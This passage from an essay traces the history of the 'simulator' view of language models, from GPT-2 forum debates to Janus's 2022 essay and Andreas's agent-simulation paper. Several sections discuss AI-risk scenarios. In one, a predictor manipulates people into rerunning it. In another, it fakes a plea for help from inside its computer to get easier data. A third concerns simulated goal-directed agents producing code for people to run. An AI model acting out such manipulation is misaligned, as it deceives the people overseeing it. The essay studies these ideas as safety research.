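The game AI Dungeon used this variety for entertainment. In December 2019, Nick Walton, a student at Brigham Young University, released the version that made it famous. It used the largest GPT-2, which Walton had trained further on interactive adventure stories. The player picks a setting and a role, such as a knight, and types any action. The program adds the action to the story so far, and the model writes what happens next. If the knight asks a dragon for its gold, the dragon may refuse and attack. The same network writes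 the dragon, the villagers who want it dead and the wizard who offers to help for a price. More than 100,000 people played within about a week. The stories often contradicted earlier events, such as who had died or where the player was, but for a few paragraphs at a time the characters had aims that conflicted with one another.

### The evidence in 2016 and in 2019

In 2016, an attentive reader had enough evidence for half of the third claim. Graves, Gwern, and Li and colleagues had each shown that one predictor could imitate many people, and that a sample, a label or a vector could determine which person it imitated. But these predictors imitated only style. To conclude that a predictor could also imitate goals, the reader had to argue that a much better predictor of speech would also have to predict what the speakers were trying to achieve. Sutskever and colleagues had published most of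 the premise in 2011, so a reader could have made this argument, but it appeared in none of the papers on imitation. By the end of 2019 the argument was no longer needed, because anyone could see a model imitate characters with goals by playing AI Dungeon.

The samples from 2016 gave almost no reason to believe the fourth claim, that such a predictor would come before a goal-directed superintelligence. Gwern's network learned to imitate Chaucer and Lincoln in March 2016, the same month AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Someone comparing the two results would reasonably have thought reinforcement learning more promising.

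By 2019 the samples were much better, but the measurements were stronger evidence. Radford and colleagues trained GPT-2 in four sizes, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. From smallest to largest, the four versions scored 46%, 55%, 60% and 63% on the last-word test described earlier, on which GPT-3 later scored 76%. Even the largest could still have improved with more training. It needed 0.98 bits per character on a sample of Wikipedia reduced to the 27 symbols Shannon used. Shannon's range for a human reader was 0.6 to 1.3 bits, and Mahoney had thought that solving AI would require reaching about 1.

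GPT-2 hadn't solved AI, so Mahoney's figure was too easy a target. But the result put machines in the range where, on his argument, further gains would increasingly have to come from understanding. A reader who knew that argument had good reason to think larger predictors would matter, and some reason to take the fourth claim seriously. The measurements couldn't show whether predictors or reinforcement learning systems would become generally capable first, however, and OpenAI was pursuing both. In April 2019, two months after it announced GPT-2, its reinforcement learning system OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2.

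## What people concluded from GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, and people soon began arguing about what it meant on blogs and forums. Many asked whether a program that only predicted the next word could understand anything, and a few asked what a much better version would be like. Their posts and comments come closer to the simulator view than the earlier writing does, although they are mostly short and were usually written for some other purpose.

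### Dreams and proofs

Scott Alexander was well prepared for GPT-2 because he had reviewed Clark's book on predictive processing two years earlier. His first essay on the model, *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?*, appeared on Slate Star Codex the week after the announcement. It discusses a sample in which GPT-2 continued a sentence about Legolas and Gimli, two heroes of *The Lord of the Rings*, attacking some orcs. The model added other characters from the book, a battle, and speeches about never forgetting the battle. But Gimli is in the middle of the fighting without taking part in it, and the number of magic rings keeps changing.

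Alexander thought GPT-2's text read like a dream because GPT-2, like the sleeping brain, makes predictions with nothing outside to correct them. He also suggested that bad prediction machines may simply sound like this.

He wrote that "modeling language necessarily involves modeling the world", which is about half of the first claim, that predicting human text well requires modelling the people and situations behind it. Two of his readers added something about the people when they discussed another sample, an essay on the causes of the American Civil War. One, called max, noticed that the model was responding to the prompt's opening words, "For today's homework assignment". The other, AISec, who worked in the area, added that without those words the system wouldn't have imitated a homework essay. The prompt had selected a kind of writer as well as a topic. These comments cover part of the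 third claim, about characters that vary with the prompt, and get the lowest grade of anticipation.

Alexander's second essay, *GPT-2 as step toward general intelligence* (2019), replied to a machine-learning researcher who had called GPT-2 a statistical pattern matcher that blends up the internet. Alexander opened by answering that people do the same thing but blend more finely (SSC Podcast, 21 February 2019). He pointed out that GPT-2 had learned skills nobody had taught it, such as counting from one to five, because they helped it predict words.

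He then imagined giving the prompt "P != NP" to a predictor with almost unlimited text and computing power. The prompt is an unproved conjecture, which implies that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Alexander argued that the simplest model for predicting the next step of any proof would probably match the structure of mathematics itself, or "the brains of the sorts of mathematicians who write proofs". The model would then produce a proof by predicting one step at a time.

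The remark about brains supplies the missing half of the first claim, so Alexander gets the lowest grade for the whole claim. His conclusion about the proof is less well supported. Amateurs have posted many failed proofs of this conjecture, and a good predictor has to predict those too, so a model given only the conjecture might well write another failed proof. Alexander's main point was about human intelligence, and he wrote that he was "trying to play down humans," so he wasn't much concerned with whose proof the model would produce.

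### One side of a Turing test

In *Implications of GPT-2* (2019), a post of only a few sentences, the LessWrong user Gurkenglas asked whose words a better model would write. Gurkenglas proposed having a future version of GPT-2 write one side of a Turing test while a human judge wrote the other. If the model passed, people could use the same method to simulate researchers working on AI safety. Running a trained model takes far less computing power than training it, so people could simulate a great many of these researchers. Gurkenglas wanted to organize them as an HCH, Christiano's name for an imaginary hierarchy in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies.

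Gurkenglas called such a model "a source of superintelligence that doesn't automatically run into utility maximizers", and added that it didn't look like AI services either, a reference to Drexler's report, which had come out the month before. At least one person had noticed, soon after GPT-2 appeared, that a powerful text predictor fitted neither the usual picture of a single agent nor the best-known alternative.

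A commenter didn't see how GPT-2 was a step towards passing a demanding Turing test. Someone, apparently Gurkenglas, replied that a good predictor can infer how intelligent a speaker is, because this helps it predict what the speaker will say next. If the speaker seems clever, the model will try to continue with something clever, but only a strong enough model will write something intelligent rather than something that just sounds deep.

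The inference works as it does with the unsigned letters. Suppose that 5% of the people who might be answering the judge are experts, and that experts give a good answer 90% of the time and everyone else 10%. After one good answer, the chance that the speaker is an expert rises from 5% to 32%, and after two it rises to 81%. People in the discussion arrived at a practical version of this: make the test easier by having a human write the first two replies.

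Another commenter wondered whether GPT-2 was a utility maximizer after all, since training makes a neural network minimize a penalty. Gurkenglas replied that a utility maximizer uses a model of the world to pick the action with the best expected result, whereas training just adjusts a network's weights to reduce the penalty. When somebody objected that the trained network might contain an implicit model of the world, Gurkenglas dropped that part of the argument and relied on what training rewards.

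The same critic then described how a very capable predictor might turn malign. It could output something that led people to run it many more times on prompts it couldn't distinguish from the current one, where the same output would be a perfectly accurate prediction. Since it wouldn't know which run it was in, its expected penalty would be close to zero.

In reply, Gurkenglas argued that training rewards only immediate accuracy. The chat with the judge begins after training, so training could not have given the model a preference about being run again. A model that tried to bring about easier runs would do worse in training, because its predictions have no effect on which text it sees next. Gurkenglas accused the critic of imagining ghosts in the machine, but called the mistake understandable because the plan was to "deliberately conjure ghosts from the machine at the end". The ghosts are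 the simulated people. On this account, a user's prompt produces them, and there is no reason to expect any before that.

The critic eventually decided that the worry was about inner optimizers, meaning that training might happen to produce a network with an aim of its own. Gurkenglas had set this possibility aside from the start, as Janus later did. They agreed on the second claim, that being trained only to predict does not make a system try to influence the world.

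Gurkenglas connected the first claim with the second and with the fifth, which is that people would get useful or dangerous work from the system through its characters. That earns the middle grade. Gurkenglas made the third claim only in part, discussing how intelligent the simulated people would be but not whether they would want different things. The fourth claim is that such a system would arrive before a goal-directed superintelligence. Gurkenglas wrote only that it wouldn't be surprising if a future GPT-2 turned out to be decisive, which isn't quite a forecast.

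The discussion ended with a disagreement about wording. One side suggested starting the prompt by announcing a transcript of a passing Turing test, and the other preferred to announce a conversation between two people. Someone remarked that it would be good to have a theory of which prompts are useful and safe. (Comments continued for more than a year. One about arithmetic cites the GPT-3 paper, so it came too late to count.)

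### The average internet user and the prizewinner

OpenAI at first released only a small version of GPT-2, which *Two Small Experiments on GPT-2* tested. In the first experiment, the prompt contained 20 questions of the form "Is a <noun> good?", half answered "yes" and half "no", and the model had to answer one more. It answered "no" 37 times out of 40 and did no better than chance.

The second experiment used Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, in which many lines begin with the name Moloch. When the prompt was a passage from the poem, the model continued the pattern, even if the experimenter had changed "Moloch" to "Lomoch". When the prompt was the model's own imitation of the poem with the same change, the model wrote something unrelated. The experimenter concluded that the model had memorized *Howl* in training and wasn't inferring the pattern from the prompt.

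Commenters proposed more ambitious uses than the experiments had tried. One suggested prompting a superhuman language model with "A brilliant solution to the AI alignment problem is...", then prompting it the same way for that solution's biggest risk. The commenter noted that this didn't seem to fit the paradigm of most AI safety work. Someone replied that a more powerful GPT-2 would give "the sort of thing an average internet user would think of" as a brilliant solution.

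The first commenter then proposed a prompt that began with a different speaker, someone who had won the Turing Award and the Fields Medal, the top prizes in computer science and mathematics, and had just had an incredible insight about alignment. The commenter thought a mediocre idea was unlikely to follow.

This underestimates the problem, because a good predictor has to consider who writes such sentences. If 99 cranks, comedians and novelists have opened a post that way for every real prizewinner, the model should expect a prizewinner's idea only about one time in a hundred. The commenter's other suggestion was better. It was to describe several important problems in computer science, each followed by the brilliant solution that somebody had actually found, and put alignment last. A crank can easily claim a prize but would find it harder to supply a series of correct solutions, so these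 are much better evidence about what kind of text it is. (An honest author might still write that nobody has solved the last problem.)

Both commenters assumed the model's apparent ability would depend on which character the prompt evoked. Janus later made the same point about people who judged GPT-3 by one prompt.

The discussion also covered whether a superhuman language model might convert the world into computing hardware. One commenter argued that anything able to answer complicated technical questions is probably a consequentialist (a system that chooses actions by their expected results) and would have a model of itself and its surroundings. An opponent answered that Omohundro's drives apply only to consequentialists. The chess computer Deep Blue evaluates only chess moves, and a language model evaluates only next words. Even if the language model had a detailed model of the world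 that included its own hardware, it would have no reason to prefer words that would get the hardware upgraded. The opponent also thought that somebody could build a superintelligent language model without solving the problems that stood in the way of a self-improving agent. This is an argument for part of the fourth claim, though not a forecast.

A third person worried that predicting intelligent agents might involve solving their problems for them, and described "a non-consequentialist AI simulating consequentialist agents". Such agents might come up with a plan consisting of code for somebody to run. This is as clear a statement as any before GPT-3 that a predictor could have no goals while the agents it simulates have them. It connects the second and third claims and touches on the danger in the fifth, so it gets the middle grade.

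Someone looking back from 2022 would also pick out this kind of phrase. The commenter mentioned it while conceding another point, and added that there was "really no reason to assume" agents would make such plans. The commenter then moved on to a long argument about the automated design of neural networks, and nobody followed up on the phrase.

The same person had already tried something similar with the small GPT-2. The prompt opened a story in which the narrator explains why they let an AI out of its box. This refers to a role-playing game where one player, as a captive AI, tries to persuade the other to release it. A good predictor would have had to write a persuasive argument for the AI to make. GPT-2 wrote that the AI was a man-eating monster, then that it was actually a human being, and introduced a woman with a gun. As another commenter fairly observed in *Two Small Experiments on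 GPT-2*, the small model was good at recognizing genre and would continue a familiar kind of text, but it sometimes switched to a different kind.

### A world model without a self

Steven Byrnes, who wrote about AI safety in his spare time, considered the subject more systematically in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, published on 22 July 2019. It proposed a system that would learn by predicting missing parts of something like all the data on the internet. Byrnes gave three examples: a computer of unlimited power using Solomonoff's method, a descendant of GPT-2, and an algorithm resembling the human neocortex, for which he cited Hawkins's *On Intelligence* and Clark's *Surfing Uncertainty*. He thus applied the idea of the predictive brain to a machine that only receives data, a step that Clark's emphasis on bodies discouraged.

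He wanted the system to have no concept of "me". It might learn from news stories that a supercomputer in Mexico was running an AI project, without concluding that it was that project. It couldn't plan to protect itself, because it wouldn't recognize anything in its model of the world as itself. To get a cure for cancer, people would ask it for the most probable story in which somebody finds one, or prompt a model like GPT-2 with "In 2030 scientists finally discovered a cure for cancer, and it was...". They would then test the cure themselves.

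A critic replied that anyone trying to predict the world does better if they know they affect it, so a good learner might well form a model of itself. Nobody could tell beforehand whether it would. Others pointed to evolution, which has no self but still produces creatures that are good at surviving. Byrnes answered that evolution optimizes by repeating whatever happened to work before, while a person can foresee a result and aim for it. He thought only the second kind of optimization was unusually dangerous, and that it required self-knowledge, but he accepted that his definitions weren't quite right.

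When a commenter mentioned Drexler's AI services, Byrnes replied that he believed that once people found the right neural architecture, self-supervised learning on the internet would lead to general AI and beyond, "leaving little narrow AI services in the dust".

### What flawed humans might say

On 7 August, Byrnes replaced the proposal with *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*. He now thought that how the system learned mattered, rather than whether it was ignorant of itself. In reinforcement learning, programmers train the whole system, including its effects on the world, whereas self-supervised learning gives them "more-or-less just a bare world model", which they decide how to use afterwards.

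Byrnes also argued for the second claim, that such a system wouldn't manipulate people to make its data easier to predict. He gave the main reason for it, which is that training only corrects predictions the model has already made, so it doesn't encourage plans to obtain easier data later. If the model stumbled on such a plan, further training would be just as likely to remove it. He limited the claim to systems that are trained on data people fix beforehand, stop learning before anyone asks them anything, and are used only to answer questions.

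Byrnes saw an advantage in learning from people. If you ask a superintelligence with alien motives to cure Alzheimer's disease, it may find a cure that exploits a loophole in the question. He would instead ask how a human would most likely find a cure in a world without advanced AI. The system would have to predict human researchers, so its answer should be the sort of cure that humans want. This connects the first claim with part of the fifth, since the predicted people do the useful work.

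But Byrnes listed imitation among the remaining problems. The system "naturally tries to predict what a flawed humans might say", he wrote, when he wanted the truth. He suggested marking some of the training texts as highly reliable and using the same mark when asking a question. In the comments he noted that GPT-2 could imitate both school essays and fan fiction, and proposed putting a special token in the 50 clearest and most insightful journal articles ever written. Gwern had used labels in a similar way to pick an author. Byrnes also suggested ignoring the predicted text and building a new way to read answers from the model's internal concepts.

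A commenter saw the difficulty more clearly, arguing that "GPT-3", then only a guess at a future model's name, might understand how to cure Alzheimer's and still not give the cure when asked. It would instead produce the most likely continuation of the prompt, which would be "what humans have said about curing Alzheimer's". This distinction between the knowledge a model has and the text it produces in a given context is central to the simulator view.

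Byrnes replied that a model trained to predict text could still learn more than the people who wrote the text knew. The best way to predict what a paper says researchers saw when they looked at a treated cell is to understand biology, and this continues to help after the model understands biology better than any human. The argument is sound because the result depends on the cell, whatever the researchers believed. One could then ask the model about an experiment that nobody had done. The commenter accepted that the model might learn this, but pointed out that where human writing on a topic is untrustworthy, the model would learn to be untrustworthy on it too.

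Byrnes came close to the third claim but didn't make it. He knew that the system could write in the voices of many kinds of people and that the context determined which, but he regarded this as an obstacle between the user and the world model. He didn't discuss what those people would want, or suggest talking to them. His purpose explains this well enough, since someone who wants a reliable answer about a drug gains nothing from the system's ability to write like a quack.

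Byrnes came closer than anyone else to the fourth claim. In the August post he called general AI through self-supervised learning alone "a live possibility but far from certain". He thought a new design resembling the brain was more likely to get there than a very large Transformer, the kind of network behind GPT-2 and GPT-3. His comment under the July post was bolder. A commenter on the August post agreed with its direction and thought self-supervised learning "much more likely to lead to AGI than reinforcement learning". Byrnes's forecast and his argument about what such a system would and wouldn't do narrowly earn the highest grade of anticipation, though the third claim is largely missing. The forecast is less remarkable because he could already look at GPT-2.

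### Pyrite and hematite

Two weeks later, on 20 August, Byrnes was less sure that his predictor would be harmless. He described a user who asks it to complete a sentence by naming a promising material for solar cells, then immediately gives it journal articles about whatever material it names. The predictor's output affects its later input, which breaks one of his own conditions.

Suppose the system is choosing between the answers "pyrite" and "hematite", and articles on pyrite tend to be confusing while articles on hematite tend to be clear. If the system searches for the most coherent text overall, including the articles to come, it might answer "hematite" because the text that follows would be easier to predict.

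Suppose the probability of "pyrite" is 60% and that of "hematite" is 40%. Suppose also that the confusing pyrite article could go in 1,000 equally likely ways, and the clear hematite article in only 10. Each complete pyrite article then has a probability of 0.6 / 1,000 = 0.0006, and each hematite article has 0.4 / 10 = 0.04. A system that picks the single most probable article will choose one about hematite, but a system that samples the next word from its probabilities will write "pyrite" 60% of the time.

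A commenter made essentially this objection, arguing that consistent probabilities for the next word don't depend on how confusing the later text will be, and that networks that sample from such probabilities, like GPT-2, aren't hard to train. Byrnes agreed that choosing hematite would be illogical, but he still feared that a future system might search for plausible stories using rough rules of thumb and make this mistake.

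His stranger example was a system that "predicts" a plea for help from inside its computer to get somebody to respond with a long string of zeros. The commenter answered that training would discourage the plea because the plea itself is a wrong prediction, even if the zeros that follow are easy to predict. Byrnes thought it might still arise as a by-product, because a system that looks for patterns everywhere could find patterns in its own workings, realize what it is, and use that knowledge when predicting. He didn't know whether language models of the time could do anything like this, and hoped somebody would run the experiment.

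Byrnes added a note to his earlier post saying he was now less confident in its argument. His critic had the stronger argument about ordinary training on a fixed set of texts, which is how GPT-3 was trained. But Byrnes was right to worry about systems whose output determines what they learn next.

### Why so few people followed this up

These ideas had a small audience. Later tallies show modest vote scores on LessWrong, with 21 points for Byrnes's July post and 30 and 18 for the two August posts. Votes are a crude measure, but Byrnes also called the subject neglected and hoped he wasn't the only one working on it.

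Other arguments about GPT-2 got much more attention. OpenAI had refused to release the full model for fear of misuse. A day after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported that academic language researchers had reacted mostly negatively. Critics claimed that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity. People who thought the model mattered mainly because it might flood the internet with fake news had little reason to ask what kind of mind, if any, was writing the text.

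Those who did discuss GPT-2's mind usually asked how much of a mind it had. A reader of *Does GPT-2 Understand Anything?* complained that the model couldn't reason with whatever understanding it had, and cited a sentence in which the model supported recycling, gave as the reason that recycling doesn't help the environment, and therefore opposed it. The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* took the model as a test of whether a network can acquire language from data alone or needs some innate knowledge. These were reasonable questions to ask about GPT-2. A speaker who changes sides mid-sentence hardly has goals, so people seldom asked whether the goals belonged to the speaker in the text or to the model.

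The evidence available to the public was also discouraging. For most of 2019, people outside OpenAI could run only the smaller versions of GPT-2. When somebody gave the small GPT-2 a prompt full of worked examples, the method that later showed what GPT-3 could do, it answered "no" to nearly everything. To take Gurkenglas's proposal seriously, a reader had to believe that the same method would work far better with a larger network and more text, and few people believed this. Gwern wrote in *Scaling hypothesis* that the idea was still so unpopular after GPT-3 that few organizations seemed likely to change their research because of it.

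Finally, the people who had the ideas were using them for other purposes. Gurkenglas wanted a way to run Christiano's hierarchy of researchers, and Byrnes wanted a safe oracle. Once Byrnes had doubts about the oracle, he had no other reason to keep studying what text predictors are like, and he later noted that he was no longer excited about this direction. Alexander had the theory, the samples and by far the largest readership, but in 2019 he used them to compare GPT-2 with the human brain. He wrote about a language model playing a character only after Janus's essay, in his newsletter Astral Codex Ten.

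## From GPT-3 to the essay "Simulators", 2020 to 2022

OpenAI built GPT-3 in much the same way as GPT-2, but with about 117 times as many parameters. By then, most of the simulator view had already been published in scattered blog posts and forum comments. GPT-3 added few premises, but it made people take the argument seriously, including some who had known it for years.

### What GPT-3 changed

Gwern knew the argument that a good enough predictor of text would have to understand what the text is about. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay he began in 2020, he called it "logically impeccable" but admitted that it had never convinced him. It reminded him of AIXI and similar methods, which solve AI in theory but would need a computer bigger than the universe. Text prediction might likewise require more text than exists, or a network might use all its capacity on surface patterns and never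 learn to reason.

He had also suspected that the benefits of size were running out, and that it might be hard to justify going beyond about 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion, and its penalty was still falling at roughly the rate that smaller models had led OpenAI to expect. Gwern knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively that this would happen where it did. (Byrnes's forecast from 2019 had no numbers in it.)

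The penalty gave little idea of what the model would be like to use. One of Gwern's examples is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because he likes sweet things like ice cream". Any reader notices the mistake, but a model that picks "he" or "she" at random loses only 1 bit. The correct sentence has 73 characters, so learning to get the pronoun right lowers the penalty by about 0.014 bits per character. Keeping track of which people in a story have died matters in fewer sentences and lowers it even less. Someone who followed the measurements in 2019 could therefore have expected a better predictor without knowing what it would write. Gwern thought no one would have expected GPT-3's jokes and stories from its scores on the usual language tests.

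People who tried GPT-3 noticed that they could now set it a task in the prompt, through an instruction or a few examples, and that its characters lasted longer. GPT-2 had managed to imitate Pope for one couplet. The philosopher Henry Shevlin found that GPT-3 could keep track of a conversation and adapt to criticism. He described his first session, a mock interview with the late fantasy author Terry Pratchett, in *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*, by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues, a collection of nine philosophers' reactions from 30 July 2020. Within a few minutes the "Pratchett" was asking who was there and pleading for help because it was scared. Shevlin didn't believe he was talking to a mind, but he still felt he ought to comfort it. In GPT-2's samples the fear would probably have disappeared within a few lines, so readers would seldom have wondered whose it was.

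### Chameleons and engines

In the same collection, the philosopher David Chalmers wrote that GPT-3 didn't look much like an agent and seemed to have no goals beyond completing text. He compared it to "a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents". He suggested that it might instead be an engine for driving many agents, and that perhaps we should then assess those agents for agency and consciousness.

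OpenAI had already called GPT-2 "chameleon-like" in 2019, referring to the style and content of its text. Chalmers applied the comparison to agents and suggested where to look for their goals. He was drawing the distinction between simulator and simulacra, though he didn't use those terms.

Chalmers described the behaviour, and Amanda Askell, a philosopher then working at OpenAI, explained it. She wrote that GPT-3 had no coherent identity or set of beliefs across contexts, because many different agents had generated the text it learned from. If the prompt is "Hi, I'm Sarah and I like science", the model refers to itself as Sarah and speaks well of science, but if the prompt introduces Bob, who considers science nonsense, it writes as Bob and speaks badly of science. Nine weeks after the GPT-3 paper, Chalmers and Askell had together stated the third claim, that a predictor produces characters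 whose goals vary with the prompt. Neither applied it to the older arguments about AI risk, and Chalmers thought human-level AI was probably still decades away.

Another contributor, Regina Rini, used the word "simulacra", as Janus later did. She called the chatbots of the day early signs of "conversational simulacra" that would blend in among real people online. But she meant imitation people in general, and she wrote that when GPT-3 speaks, "it is only us speaking". Chalmers came much closer to Janus's idea, though he didn't use the word.

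### Learning to write prompts

Other early users came to the view through practice. In *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality*, Arram Sabeti (2020) gave GPT-3 four slightly different prompts for the beginning of a story, ran each five times, and concluded that a failure at a task proves only that the prompt didn't work. In *GPT-3 Creative Fiction*, a collection of stories, poems and parodies, Gwern likewise wrote that one holds a dialogue with GPT-3 and teaches it through prompts instead of programming it in the normal way.

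In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) tested how much the prompt mattered. They used a version of GPT-3, which they took to be the 13-billion-parameter one, to translate from French to English, and scored the results by their overlap with human translations. With OpenAI's prompt and no examples, the model scored 18.7. Ten examples raised this to 27.9. With a plainer prompt, which put "French:" before the sentence and "English:" after it, the model scored 33.3 without any examples.

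A prompt without the ten examples did better than one with them, which suggests that the examples weren't teaching the model to translate. Reynolds and McDonell concluded that examples mainly help the model locate a task it has already learned. Adding one example to the plain prompt even lowered the score, to 27.6, because the model sometimes treated the example as the start of a story and continued it.

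Another of their prompts introduced a masterful translator who translates the phrase flawlessly. It scored 32.9, so describing an expert worked well, but no better than using two labels and two colons. The experiment covered only one task, and it is stronger evidence that a prompt selects a kind of document than that it selects a kind of person.

The paper did discuss people in its theory. Reynolds and McDonell wrote that predicting language requires models of human behaviour and the physical world, which is the first claim. They also described GPT-3 as resembling "a superposition of authors", since its probabilities cover every way that any person might continue the prompt. If you ask it to explain things simply and point out your mistakes, it may write a comedy in which an increasingly exasperated expert tells you that you are always wrong. Presenting the exchange as a lesson between a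 teacher and a student makes it more likely to stay useful, because people already know how such a scene goes.

This doesn't guarantee a good teacher. One of their prompts starts with a question about how to make sure that advanced AI is aligned, then describes an "Expert Generator" that simulates the person best qualified to answer, and GPT-3 completed it with Elon Musk as the expert.

The same month, Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, presented a tool for writing fiction with GPT-3. It generated several continuations and let the writer continue each of them, so the story grew like a tree. They explained that branches can differ because chance takes the same situation in different directions, or because the text leaves the situation itself open. For example, the text so far may not show whether a mysterious mentor is good or evil, and the mentor will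 then turn out good in some branches and evil in others.

They compared this with a machine imagined by the physicist David Deutsch, which could generate a virtual version of any physically possible environment. They called language models a first approximation of it. This is very close to calling them simulators, but the paper is about software for writers. Five people had tested the software and written the equivalent of thousands of pages.

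The two papers contain the first and third claims and part of the fifth, that people would get work from the system through its characters. They don't discuss the second claim, that training a system only to predict doesn't make it try to influence the world, or compare GPT-3 with the agents that writers on AI risk had expected. They also aren't independent of the 2022 essay. A commenter on that essay said Janus was a joint name for two people called Kyle and Laria, which are McDonell's and Reynolds's first names. So the people behind "Simulators" had published much of its content 19 months earlier.

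### Why the essay took until 2022

Before GPT-3, Janus, like many others, had generated text with character-by-character networks of the kind Karpathy made popular in 2015, and enjoyed the occasional hints of understanding. But by Janus's own account, Janus never asked what would happen if such networks kept getting better at prediction, and later called this a "huge mistake". When Janus asked Karpathy about this in 2022, he said he hadn't thought about it either, and he didn't seem to know why.

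These are memories, which are usually poor evidence of what people foresaw. But people usually err by remembering that they knew something all along, and Janus and Karpathy remember not knowing, so they are probably right. It is more doubtful that this was a huge mistake. The step looks short to someone who has used GPT-3, but in 2015 the networks could barely write a coherent sentence, and Gwern had good reasons for doubt.

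Janus had assumed that simulated people would come only after superintelligence, unless somebody copied a human brain first. That would be reasonable if a simulation had to contain everything it represents, but a language model can leave most things undecided. In a story, for example, the contents of a fridge don't have to be settled until a character opens it. GPT-3 could also continue a page of text convincingly, even though the page left out nearly everything about the person who wrote it. Janus concluded that records of what people do, such as their writing, might be enough to recreate human-level behaviour without copying anyone's brain.

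Janus came to the word "simulator" by using GPT-3, and reported never consciously deciding to adopt it. After hours of generating text, the word seemed to describe what was happening. Some of these sessions ran to hundreds of pages, because GPT-3 kept responding to its own questions by generating new ones that Janus most wanted to ask it. Most researchers tested the model on short questions with correct answers, so they saw something quite different. The blogger nostalgebraist compared such testing to meeting a superintelligent alien and reporting only its IQ, measured while it was blackout drunk and playing eight games of chess.

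Long use of language models explains where the simulator view came from better than it explains the delay between GPT-3 and "Simulators", which was mostly the time it took somebody to write the view down. Janus later wrote that the essay's ideas had mostly formed about two years before it came out, and that it would probably not exist if other people hadn't insisted. Janus had even tried to avoid writing it by giving GPT-3 an outline, and some of the resulting passages are in the published version.

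Nostalgebraist's reaction to the essay helps explain why nobody did so sooner. Nostalgebraist was underwhelmed at first, thinking that all of it was obvious to anyone who had worked with these models, but later came to value having a name for the idea. Before the essay, when somebody treated GPT-3 as an agent trying to maximize something, or judged it by how well it answered in a single step, nostalgebraist felt that they were wrong but had to work out a new argument each time. Afterward, nostalgebraist could just say that they weren't thinking of GPT as a simulator.

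So the people who knew the model best had little reason to write down what seemed obvious to them, and those who had only seen test scores were unlikely to think of it. Base models were also awkward to use. *preface to simulacra and simulation selections from the work* gives the example of GPT-3 sorting a list of numbers better when the prompt looked like a tutorial on Python's sorting function. To get working software from a base model, someone would have to write the beginning of a document likely to end in working software, which is difficult. Early in 2022 OpenAI began giving customers, by default, versions of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, so newcomers were less likely to use a base model.

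### What the essay added

By September 2022, separate texts had stated the first, second, third and fifth claims. The fourth, that ordinary machine learning would produce such a system before anyone built a goal-directed superintelligence, had largely changed from a forecast into an observation. Janus brought these claims together in "Simulators" and credited Gurkenglas's short 2019 post as the earliest discussion that Janus knew of. Janus did not mention Byrnes's posts, which a commenter later pointed out.

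The essay's best-known addition is its vocabulary, and its main theoretical addition is the prediction orthogonality thesis, which Janus derived from Bostrom's 2012 orthogonality thesis. Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. If that is true, and it is possible in principle to predict agents, then a predictor can simulate agents with any goal.

The thesis depends on what a model is trained to do. A program rewarded for winning at chess gets better at winning, but a language model trained on records of beginners' games learns to blunder as often as beginners do, and a better predictor will imitate their mistakes more accurately. Similarly, a villain in a story wants to win, but a model may well write the villain's downfall because stories about arrogant villains tend to end that way. Training has not made the model favor either the villain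 or the hero.

In 2019 a commenter described "a non-consequentialist AI simulating consequentialist agents" as a possibility. Janus later gave a reason to expect it whenever a predictor learns from people who want different things. The thesis that a predictor can simulate agents with any goal is about what the objective of prediction allows. A particular model trained on human text might still do badly at portraying a goal that no human has had or imagined.

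Janus also argued against describing a base model in existing terms such as "agent". Many people who had used GPT-3 still thought of it as an agent of some kind. Gwern, for example, had said that anyone who uses it for long enough begins to see an agent that only cares about playing roles. Janus thought the evidence gave no reason to assume an agent behind the roles, and compared this to saying that physics is an agent that cares about obeying the laws of physics. Gwern's description also suggests that the model would seek easier roles, which training gives it no reason to do. After talking to Gwern, Janus thought Gwern's view was closer to describing physics as something that minimizes free energy, as in Friston's theory of the brain. Two people with similar experience of the model could therefore agree on how it behaved and still describe it differently.

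The first argument against calling GPT-3 an oracle was that training rewards realistic text, whether or not it is true. Janus added that a language model, unlike a program that labels photographs, can take its own output as input and continue indefinitely. Someone who thinks of the model as an oracle will ask it for the answer straight away. Starting a text in which a person works out the answer often gives a better result, and someone who thinks of the model as a simulator is more likely to try that.

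Janus objected to Christiano's term "mimicry" because it suggests copying one person. Most prompts describe situations that never occurred in the training text, so the model has to combine what it has learned from many sources. Janus also claimed that a predictor can outperform everyone it learned from, and cited Decision Transformer, a network that learns to predict actions from recorded attempts at a task. This evidence was poor. Janus wrote that the network had matched the best methods after training on random attempts, but a commenter who had run such experiments reported that with random data the network reached only 4% of the performance it reached with expert data.

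### Andreas's version

Three months after "Simulators", Jacob Andreas, a language researcher at MIT, published a similar view in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022). He argued that language models sometimes infer the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote the text so far, and that these inferences affect what they write next. He called this "agent simulation". In his example, a text says that rutabagas are sentient and is about to give the best evidence. To predict the next words well, a model has to guess what else a person with this belief would believe, even though the belief is false and presumably rare.

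Andreas demonstrated the idea with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another, and a third believe both, even where they contradict each other. Each article has one author. Andreas generated 10,000 unsigned articles of ten statements each and trained a small network to predict them. Of the articles the network then generated, 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% the second, and 36% only the third. A simple program could identify the kind of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state partway through an article. When Andreas started the network in the average state for the first kind, 89% of what it generated fitted that kind.

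This is the example of the unsigned letters with the hard part included, because the network had to learn the descriptions of the authors itself. Andreas concluded that the network as a whole clearly wasn't an agent with something to communicate, because its beliefs changed from one article to the next. It could still be made to behave like any of the three kinds of author. In a footnote, he applied this to real language models, writing that their beliefs "exist only for individual agents being modeled in context". Janus would have said that these beliefs belong to the simulacra.

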